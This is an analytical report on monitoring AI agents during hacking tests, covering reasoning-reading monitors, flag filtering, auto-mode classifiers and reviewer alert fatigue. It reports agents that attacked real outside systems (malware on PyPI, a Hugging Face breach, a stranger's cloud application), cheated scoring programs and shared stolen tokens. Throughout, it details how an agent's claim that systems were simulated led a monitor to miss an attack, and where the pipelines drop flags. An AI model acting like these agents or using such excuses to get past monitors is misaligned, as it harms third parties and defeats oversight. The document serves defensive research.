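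AI agents could also raise more questions than a control team can answer. The ECB expects the lead of a control team to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on a single test while the red team is active, and each of the other members 8 to 16. Developers may run thousands of agents within three days. Suppose that 5,000 agents take 1,000 actions each and that one action in 1,000 prompts a question to the control team. At ten minutes per question, answering them would take about 830 hours, or roughly 12 people working around the clock for three days. Software would have to check most actions against the scope and pass on only the ones it couldn't resolve.

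Even confirming that an attack wasn't theirs is harder for AI developers than for red team managers. A manager can ask a handful of colleagues, but a developer has to search the records of every run that could have reached the victim. OpenAI didn't at first recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first search was incomplete. A developer needs a complete list of its runs, and of the networks each one could reach, before it can tell a victim that its agents weren't involved.

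## What monitors that read the agent's reasoning catch and miss

AI companies commonly monitor their agents with other language models, which read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. That reasoning can be as unreliable as the answers an agent gives when questioned. When Anthropic replayed its July incidents through one of these monitors, the agent's reasoning led the monitor to miss one attack but was the only thing that revealed another.

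### How a language-model monitor works

The monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. Software gives it part of an agent's transcript, and it returns a verdict or a score. If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the excerpt.

A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. In the Harrow Freight example, it might get the agent's reasoning, the command that scans the mail server, and the result. If its prompt also includes the list of systems in scope, it can check whether the server is on it. Otherwise it has only the agent's claim that the server is part of the test.

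Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors that the company ran on its employees' use of Claude. One read only the agent's latest reasoning and next action. The other also read what came before, including the instructions and the results of earlier commands. For the most common agent software, the first monitor read every step that included extended reasoning. The second read a quarter of the steps in which the agent took an action, plus everything the first had flagged.

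A monitor can also write out reasoning of its own before it gives a verdict. Anthropic switched its second monitor to this method and tested both versions on 69 transcripts in which a model had completed a harmful side task. The share flagged rose from 70% to 93%, but the share of ordinary internal traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. On these figures the likelihood ratio fell from about 230 to 93. The new version missed less, but each of its flags was weaker evidence of harm. (The comparison is rough, because the two traffic figures come from different periods.)

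### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Even a low flag rate produces more flags than people can read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. The same paper infers from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review.

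A second stage of software selects which flags people see. Anthropic's version first removed common kinds of false alarm, which eliminated 95% of the flags in April. A tool then summarised the remaining transcripts in layers and passed the most worrying cases to researchers. If the filter still removed 95%, about 5,000 of the 100,000 weekly flags would remain, and people would review about one in a hundred of those. A correct flag therefore has to pass the filter and then rank near the top for a person to see it.

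Anthropic tested the second stage by mixing five transcripts of attacks set up by staff into a day's traffic, and the software forwarded four. In real use, the second stage dropped at least two important incidents that the first stage had flagged. In both, Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Neither incident reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on more catastrophic risks. Anthropic also acknowledged that it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many correct flags each change removed.

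### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

In a replay, researchers feed a finished transcript to a monitor and count what it flags. For its alignment assessment in September, Anthropic replayed the three July incidents through its main offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 and a second-stage filter. It had designed this monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions.

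The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the run that put malware on PyPI. The agent kept writing that the internet was simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

The April version of the monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If the newer version does the same, its 1% flag rate on the supply-chain attack was about the same as its rate on ordinary work. Its likelihood ratio for this incident would then be close to 1, so a flag would be almost no evidence of an attack.

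The results of the agent's commands contained evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies classed 79% as likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the agent clearly treated the evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1%. A monitor that reads the reasoning gets the same one-sided commentary with every result. However, the 79% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because builders of practice targets try to make them look real, and copies of the model might also class many results from a practice target as real.

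The monitor caught Opus 4.7 more easily, flagging about 50% of its actions during the attack on the company that shared the fictional target's name. This agent accepted that the company was real but argued that it must be part of the exercise. That argument may be less likely to get past a monitor than the claim that nothing is real, which would explain the difference between the two results.

The monitor flagged the incident in which the internal research model broke into a stranger's cloud application, but probably only because the agent noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, commands or results, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed. The agent stopped attacking as soon as it realised that the company was real, so an alert that depended on this realisation would have come after the break-in, at about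 the time the attack was ending anyway.

A monitor can't rely on such admissions. Anthropic also ran Mythos 5 through 150 simulated versions of a misconfigured hacking task, and it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. In about three-quarters of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never wrote that both the systems and the people were real. The whole setting was in fact a simulation, but a monitor that flagged only full admissions would have missed all of the roughly 123 harmful runs.

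Anthropic did not include the January incident in these replays. It might have been as difficult for a monitor as the Mythos 5 case, because the early version of Opus 4.6 described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. In about 1% of them, the model suggested the systems might belong to a stranger.

A monitor also can't flag an action it doesn't read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that the monitor read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the cyber incidents took place. Random sampling at that rate would have covered about four of the nearly 1,900 actions in Mythos 5's run. The chance of at least one flag would have been about 4% if the monitor saw the agent's reasoning and about 85% if it didn't. For Opus 4.7's attack, which lasted about 150 actions, the chance would have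 been about 14%, even though the monitor flags half of such actions when it reads them. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

### Why auto mode blocked so little of one attack

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action an agent proposes against a set of block rules, unless another rule explicitly allows the action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software asks the user whether to continue.

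In Anthropic's replays, auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. If every action had the same independent chance of being blocked, the user would be asked after an average of about 7 actions by Mythos 5, 11 by Opus 4.7 and 3,100 by the internal model. These are rough estimates because real blocks tend to cluster, but at 7% the user might never be asked. In an overnight test, there may also be no user to answer.

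The 7% probably results from the classifier's exemption for intended capture-the-flag activity. The internal model's target was offline, and the model was scanning and attacking neighbouring machines, much as an agent in a legitimate test might. Whether an attack was intended depends on which machines the testers had in mind, and the agent's commands don't show that.

Removing the exemption would make the classifier interrupt even more permitted attacks, and Anthropic already leaves auto mode out of its hacking tests because it flags too much. The classifier would also have allowed most of a real attack. A longer list of suspicious techniques would not fix these problems. The exemption has to cover particular targets rather than a style of activity.

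In a small number of reruns, Anthropic also let the agents continue after a block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The internal model rarely tried to resume its attack. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the classifier blocked again. Blocking half of the actions may therefore be enough to stop one agent, but another may keep trying until somebody ends the run.

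### OpenAI's more optimistic account

OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's reasoning, actions and longer sequences of activity for signs of misbehaviour such as deception, data theft and attempts to bypass security controls. The company says its current system would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The value of that warning depends on what counts as the breach. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran commands there at 16:07. A page one day before the extraction would have come before an agent shared the 14 stolen login tokens on the morning of 10 July, but a page one day before the first commands might have come a few hours after the tokens were shared.

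OpenAI's monitor may have succeeded where Anthropic's failed because of what the agents wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scoring program, so its monitor could read something close to an admission, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning contained an excuse.

But OpenAI's claim is hard to assess without figures. The company does not say how many transcripts it replayed, what behaviour would have triggered the page, or how many pages harmless hacking runs would have caused that week. It is similarly vague about auto-review, a feature of its programming tool Codex in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each run it tested.

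The scale of the incident also made it easier to detect. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the review by METR and Redwood Research, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat, involving about 700 agents. If a monitor's errors were independent, a 1% chance of flagging each agent would give it a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 700. The agents shared messages and methods, so the true figure could be much lower. But a monitor that needs hundreds of agents to produce one alert would be of little use against a lone agent like Mythos 5.

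### Showing the reasoning, hiding it, or doing both

Developers can show the monitor the agent's reasoning, hide it, or get separate judgements with and without it and compare them. The table applies these designs to Anthropic's results. Its last column is inferred from the other two because Anthropic's replays did not test a combined design.

| Incident | Reasoning shown | Reasoning hidden | Alert if either judgement raises a flag |
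|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Caught |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of attack actions flagged | No published result | Caught |
| Internal research model | Caught once the agent described the harm | Nothing flagged | Caught, but late |

Showing a monitor the agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, as well as harm that isn't visible in the commands. It also exposes the monitor to every excuse the agent writes down. Excuses are a particular problem in hacking tests, where "this is only a simulation" is usually true.

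Hiding the agent's reasoning removes the excuse but may turn the monitor into a detector of hacking in general, because without the reasoning, an attack on a stranger looks much like an attack on a practice target. The 50% for Mythos 5 is close to the rate for Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which flagged more than 40% of the turns in the same transcripts, including many before the agents reached the internet. The improvement from 1% to 50% would be useless if the monitor also flagged half of the actions in harmless runs.

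In a setup with two separate judgements, one copy of the monitor reads everything, including the agent's reasoning, and another reads only the commands and results. Neither sees the other's verdict. Raising an alert whenever either copy does would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce both copies' false alarms. In hacking tests, the copy without the reasoning could raise many false alarms.

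A disagreement between the copies is more useful as a reason to check a fact. Suppose an agent attacks Harrow Freight's mail server and writes that the server is simulated. The copy that reads this approves the attack, and the other copy flags it. Software can then check the server's address against the test's list of permitted addresses, and alert a reviewer to the false claim only if the address isn't there. The same check would have exposed Mythos 5's contact with PyPI if that test had come with such a list.

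All of these designs may become less effective over time, since Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

### How little a few successful replays prove

Anthropic's offline monitor caught two of three incidents, an observed detection rate of 67%. With so few incidents, true rates from 9% to 99% are reasonably compatible with that result (95% confidence interval).

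A perfect record doesn't help much either. Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents. Suppose this means three out of three. A monitor with a true detection rate of d catches three independent incidents in a row with a probability of d³. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which such a streak would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$d^3 = 0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad d \approx 0.29$$

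A monitor with a 70% miss rate could therefore have caught every incident so far. The table gives the intervals for the published counts, with OpenAI's statement treated as one success in one incident.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's current monitor, 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| Anthropic's offline monitor, 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Anthropic's live monitor, assumed 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
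| Anthropic's second stage, 4 of 5 staged attacks | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| A hypothetical monitor, 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |

The thousands of actions in each transcript don't make these intervals much narrower, because they all come from one agent pursuing one plan, often with the same excuse. A monitor that accepts the excuse once will probably accept it again. Counting the four Opus 4.7 runs separately wouldn't narrow the intervals much either, because all four attacked the same company for the same reason.

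The intervals are also valid only if past incidents resemble future ones and nobody designed the monitor with those past incidents in mind. Anthropic built its live monitor after its July incidents to detect escapes and unexpected internet access, then tested it on the same incidents. OpenAI's claim also concerns a system it expanded after the attack. Hindsight makes both results look better than they would on a new incident. The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more informative because its designers had not prepared it for that transcript. Anthropic now runs an additional classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, but replaying the old transcripts can't establish whether it would flag an agent that gave a different excuse.

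The comparison between 1% and 50% is more reliable than most of these results because the researchers used the same transcript and monitor and changed only whether the monitor could read the reasoning. It is good evidence that an agent's reasoning can make a monitor fail, but a test of one transcript with one monitor provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The most serious gap is that none of the replays comes with a false-alarm rate for ordinary hacking tests. If the live monitor caught every incident but also ended 10% of harmless runs, it would have ended about 14,100 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, and testers might well have switched it off.

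Harmless runs are easy to find, unlike real incidents. Anthropic has more than 140,000 transcripts in which its searches found no break-in. It could replay a random 3,000 of them through each monitor, and if none set off a false alarm, it could be 95% confident that the monitor's false alarm rate was below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still be too high for half of the alerts to be correct at Anthropic's base rate, but the test would rule out a monitor that ends one harmless run in ten.

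### What companies publish about their monitors

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what AI companies disclose about monitoring the agents they use internally. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, knows of only two companies that have published anything on the subject, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do.

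GovAI concludes that outsiders can't tell from this information how well the monitoring works. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. Its April test partly addresses this gap, since four of five staged attacks got through the second stage, but the test is too small to answer the criticism.

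The missing figures matter because losses at each stage compound. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. Only 65% of attacks then lead to a response. If the monitor reads only half of all runs, the share drops to 32%, but a company that published only the monitor's detection rate would still report 90%.

GovAI wants companies to report the share of activity they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. It also wants them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. These requests are sensible, but they all concern attacks that a monitor should catch. For hacking tests, companies would also need to publish how often the monitor flags permitted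 attacks, since a monitor could do well on all of GovAI's measures by flagging nearly everything.

Outside assessors could check some of this from within a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they examine which flags the company escalates, how quickly people review them, and how reviewers handled past flags. The findings could quickly go out of date because companies keep changing their monitors. Such work is also expensive. For their review of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research used AI-assisted analysis that cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and needed six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned.

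## How reviewers respond as false alarms accumulate

Laboratory experiments suggest that few reviewers would judge the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. People overlook rare targets, and they answer fewer alarms when most alarms are false. But ignoring an unreliable alarm can be sensible. Air traffic controllers also kept responding to true alerts even though nearly half their alerts were false.

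The most direct evidence from AI oversight comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who approved an agent's commands one at a time caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

### Reluctance or reduced ability

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, uses separate measures for how well reviewers distinguish real incidents from false alarms and how willing they are to call something harmful. It assumes that real incidents look more dangerous to reviewers than false alarms on average, but that the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It is not the detection rate d in the earlier formulas. The decision threshold is the level of apparent danger at which the reviewer escalates.

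If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, two observable shares are enough to calculate sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of real incidents that the reviewer escalates, and F is the share of false alarms she escalates. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table shows an invented reviewer in her first week and two ways her work might change.

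| Reviewer | Real incidents escalated | False alarms escalated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, if she becomes more reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Later, if she becomes less able to tell cases apart | 50% | 16% | 1 |

A reviewer's miss rate could rise from 16% to 50% because she has become more reluctant to escalate or because her judgement has deteriorated, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which. If she has only become more reluctant, her manager can ask her to escalate weaker cases, and she will catch as many incidents as before with no more false alarms than before. If her judgement has deteriorated, the same request will produce far more false alarms for each extra incident she catches.

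The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. For a reviewer who sees only alerts, the relevant base rate is the monitor's precision, q. Let C_M be the cost of dismissing a real incident, C_F the cost of escalating a false alarm, and L the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the alert. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the incident is real are L × q/(1 − q). Escalating is the better choice when these odds, multiplied by C_M, exceed C_F. The best threshold is therefore

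$$L^{*} = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

On Anthropic's runs, an alert from the imagined monitor has odds of about 1 to 260 of being correct. If missing a break-in is 10 times as bad as a needless escalation, the reviewer should escalate only on evidence that is at least 26 times as common in real break-ins as in permitted attacks. A connection to an address outside the scope could easily meet that threshold, but an aggressive-looking exploit would not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.26, and the reviewer should escalate unless the evidence is at least about four times as common in permitted attacks as in real break-ins.

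So a reviewer who dismisses nearly every alert may be doing what the formula recommends, given how she weighs a needless escalation against a missed attack. She can weigh them wrongly, because escalating means waking a colleague or ending a colleague's experiment, whereas a miss mostly hurts a stranger.

A second look can improve sensitivity as well as move the threshold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the second stage had only raised the threshold, without improving sensitivity, the same cut in false alarms would have raised misses to about 41%. The sample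 contained only 52 unauthorised actions, so these figures are rough.

### Five explanations for a poor response

At least five mechanisms could weaken reviewers' responses as false alarms accumulate. They can operate together, but they predict different patterns and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: repetition dulls the reaction to a familiar signal | Responses weaken with each repeat, even if the alerts are correct, and recover when the alert changes its appearance | Fewer repeats, more varied alerts |
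| Learned distrust: past false alarms give the source a bad reputation | Responses stay weak for a while after the source improves | Show reviewers the source's recent record |
| Workload: other tasks compete for attention | Responses are slow at busy times, however accurate the alerts | More staff, fewer competing tasks |
| Falling vigilance: attention drifts when nothing happens for a long time | Sensitivity declines during a shift and recovers after a break | Shorter shifts, planted test cases |
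| Rational discounting: reviewers want stronger evidence from a source that is usually wrong | The threshold rises as precision falls, but sensitivity stays the same | Higher precision, clear guidance on costs |

A heavy workload would slow reviewers down even if every alert were correct, so workload alone is not alert fatigue in the strict sense. Reviewers may also reasonably give alerts less weight after many false alarms. This can look just like fatigue, but a rested reviewer would do it too, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder would achieve little.

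### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. About 0.4% of the imagined monitor's alerts on Anthropic's runs would be real break-ins, which falls between those two thresholds of 0.15% and 1%.

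Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of the cases in that period, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed only 12%. The false positive rate was higher in the session, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance.

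Evans and colleagues regard such effects mainly as a change in threshold. Their figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so sensitivity may also have been lower in the clinic. However, 50 cancers are too few to establish a gap of that size. The radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings.

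*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) reports that in laboratory searches, d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from other items, did not change with prevalence. When targets were rare, people were less willing to call an item a target and gave up sooner when they hadn't found one. Giving up early would especially matter with hacking transcripts, because Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target before it found the real company. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts might well stop before that point.

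Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct an answer. Alert software could easily allow such corrections by letting reviewers reopen an alert they have just closed.

Attention also drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for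 most of the prevalence effect. The researchers do not call it the only cause. The study relied on self-reports, and tiredness could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

How long reviewers spend on alerts could help separate these causes. In the same experiment, people took slightly longer to decide that a display had no target when their minds had wandered, but less time when targets were rare. If a company's reviewers dismiss alerts faster and faster, they are probably giving up early or have become more reluctant to escalate. Slow, inaccurate dismissals would suggest that their attention is drifting.

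Rarity doesn't always make people reluctant to report a target. In other experiments, as threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to include milder examples in the category. Feedback on mistakes may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because participants in the mind-wandering experiment received no feedback and still missed more of the rare targets. "Suspicious behaviour" is a vaguer category than the letter T, so people who review agents might broaden it and escalate more false alarms instead of missing more incidents.

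The prevalence effect can also reduce the benefit of automated protection. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition. The paper calls this a prevalence paradox, because software that stops more attacks leaves people worse at noticing the rest. The software would usually still be worth having. Going from 20% to 1% reduces the number of attacks from 60 to three, so the software could increase the number of successful attacks only if fewer than three of the 60 would have succeeded without it.

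A monitor that raises alerts removes harmless runs from the reviewer's pile, so real incidents make up a larger share of what remains. An email filter has the opposite effect because it removes harmful messages. The paradox therefore applies more to live monitors that automatically block attacks and leave people to find the ones that get through.

### Planting known cases

Remedies for the prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms.

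*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such bursts with known targets scattered through the task. The 102 students searched displays, 10% of which contained a real target, and got feedback only on the additional test displays. Both methods improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments, however, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A developer who planted transcripts of the 2026 break-ins might therefore make reviewers better at spotting a repeat of those incidents but do little to help them detect other attacks.

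Airports already plant images of fictitious weapons in X-rays of luggage, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted cases would still let a developer measure the share of real incidents that its reviewers catch, which is otherwise very hard to do.

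### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

When an alarm is usually false, people may stop answering it, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with aircraft cockpit alarms. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. The remaining students answered all of the alarms or none.

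Matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose people can't tell true alarms from false ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If 75% of the alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If a miss is much worse than a needless check, answering every alarm is better still. The students had evidently noticed how reliable the alarms were, but most did not make the best use of that knowledge.

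At the precision expected in Anthropic's tests, a reviewer who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms would open about five of the 1,415 alerts and have roughly a 2% chance of finding even one break-in. This is an extrapolation, because the share of true alarms in the experiment never fell below 25%. A company can also require reviewers to open every alert, though it is harder to make them read each one properly.

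False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well without one. A perfectly rational operator's compliance would depend only on how often alarms are correct, and their reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied people who did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for faults. An aid that tended to miss faults reduced only reliance, but one that gave false alarms reduced both. A general distrust of the aid would explain why false alarms reduced reliance, which rational discounting does not predict.

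Student pilots behaved more rationally in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which varied how often a traffic alert gave false alarms. As false alarms increased, the pilots complied with the alert less and performed better on the task that stood in for flying. They seem to have moved their attention from the alert to that task, since overloaded pilots would have been more likely to get worse at both.

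In other laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was valid, although their workload affected how much this helped. Reviewers of hacking tests can check an alarm if they have the test's scope and the destination address. Without this information, they must judge the alarm mostly by the monitor's reputation.

### A field test with air traffic controllers

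Laboratory participants are usually students with nothing at stake. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among professionals instead. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US control centres, where software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether the aircraft changed course, and how quickly the controller responded.

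Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were not slower to respond to true ones, did not ignore more of them, and did not let more aircraft get too close. The controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This is good evidence that a high rate of false alarms doesn't always lead to a poor response, but it's probably weak evidence about AI tests. A controller watches the aircraft on radar and can spot a conflict without the alert, whereas someone reviewing thousands of agent runs may learn of a break-in only because a monitor flagged it. Controllers are also vividly aware of the harm a miss can do, and under the formula for the best threshold, it's best to answer nearly every alert when misses are that harmful. Five centres may also be too few to reveal a modest effect.

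Their data also did not cover alerts that are almost always wrong, which do occur in air traffic control. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in an area of West African airspace were false. That is close to the share expected from the imagined monitor on Anthropic's runs, but the controllers' system produced only about one alert a day over 11 months. Boredom with a constant stream of alerts is therefore unlikely to be a problem there, and distrust is more plausible.

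### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic found in 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests, up from the 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are too permissive, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval as well as on how carefully users judge them. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users who approve 97% would then be rejecting about 30 requests for every dangerous one, which is hardly evidence that they are too permissive. Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are able to say no. But a plan for a whole project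 gives people much more to disagree with than a command to run some tests.

Planted commands provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. This detection rate counts only responses to the dangerous command, so the harmlessness of most requests can't explain why it is low.

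Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after at least 50 requests. This looks like alert fatigue, but it could also be a higher threshold for refusing requests. If testers at first rejected 3% of harmless requests, as ordinary users do, their d′ (a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones) would have been about 0.9, which is low. If that rate stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell the two apart. If the rate dropped to about 0.5%, d′ would be unchanged, and they would only have become less willing to refuse. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so either explanation is possible.

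Part of the decline could also come from careless testers being overrepresented among those who reached 50 requests, since someone who approves everything immediately gets through more requests. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to have placed the dangerous command at a random point and compared testers who completed equally long sessions. The testers also had less reason than most users to worry about damage, because they weren't working on their own projects.

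Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and its earlier, more cautious account said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment shows how people click through requests in an ordinary session. A trained reviewer with a whole afternoon to read ten flagged transcripts might do far better.

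Many users respond to frequent permission requests by avoiding them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or turned off further prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Testers could similarly bypass or disable a live monitor that keeps ending harmless runs, in which case reviewers would not see its alerts.

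### Dismissed flags on training environments

The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct flags were judging flawed training environments, a different kind of material. A training environment is an automatically scored task on which a model practises. Some can be solved only by cheating, and others accidentally reward it. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person decided whether each flag was correct.

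When Anthropic froze its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for flaws of this kind and reinstated them only after fixing them. At a base rate of 10%, the imagined monitor would have a precision of about 91%, and reviewers would have little reason to distrust it. If its false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%, its precision would be only 50%. Anthropic doesn't publish the real figures, but it says it wants to improve its systems' precision, which suggests that false alarms were part of the problem.

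Workload is another possible explanation, since cheating and configuration errors were appearing faster than the company could deal with them. The consequences of upholding or dismissing a flag may have mattered too. Upholding one takes an environment out of training immediately, while the harm from a flawed environment appears later, if at all, in the behaviour of a model that has trained on many others.

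That harm can be serious. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to complete its task. Leaving a few bad environments in a much larger collection by wrongly dismissing flags would presumably do less damage than training on those 80, but the experiment suggests reviewers should uphold a flag on fairly little evidence.

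Anthropic's plan to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag should help if reviewers were too reluctant to uphold flags. It would help less if they were overloaded, because stricter criteria mean more work on each flag. To find out which problem it has, the company could give reviewers a mix of environments it already knows to be sound or flawed, at busy and quiet times, and count both the flawed ones they pass and the sound ones they call flawed.

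## Evidence from security operations centres

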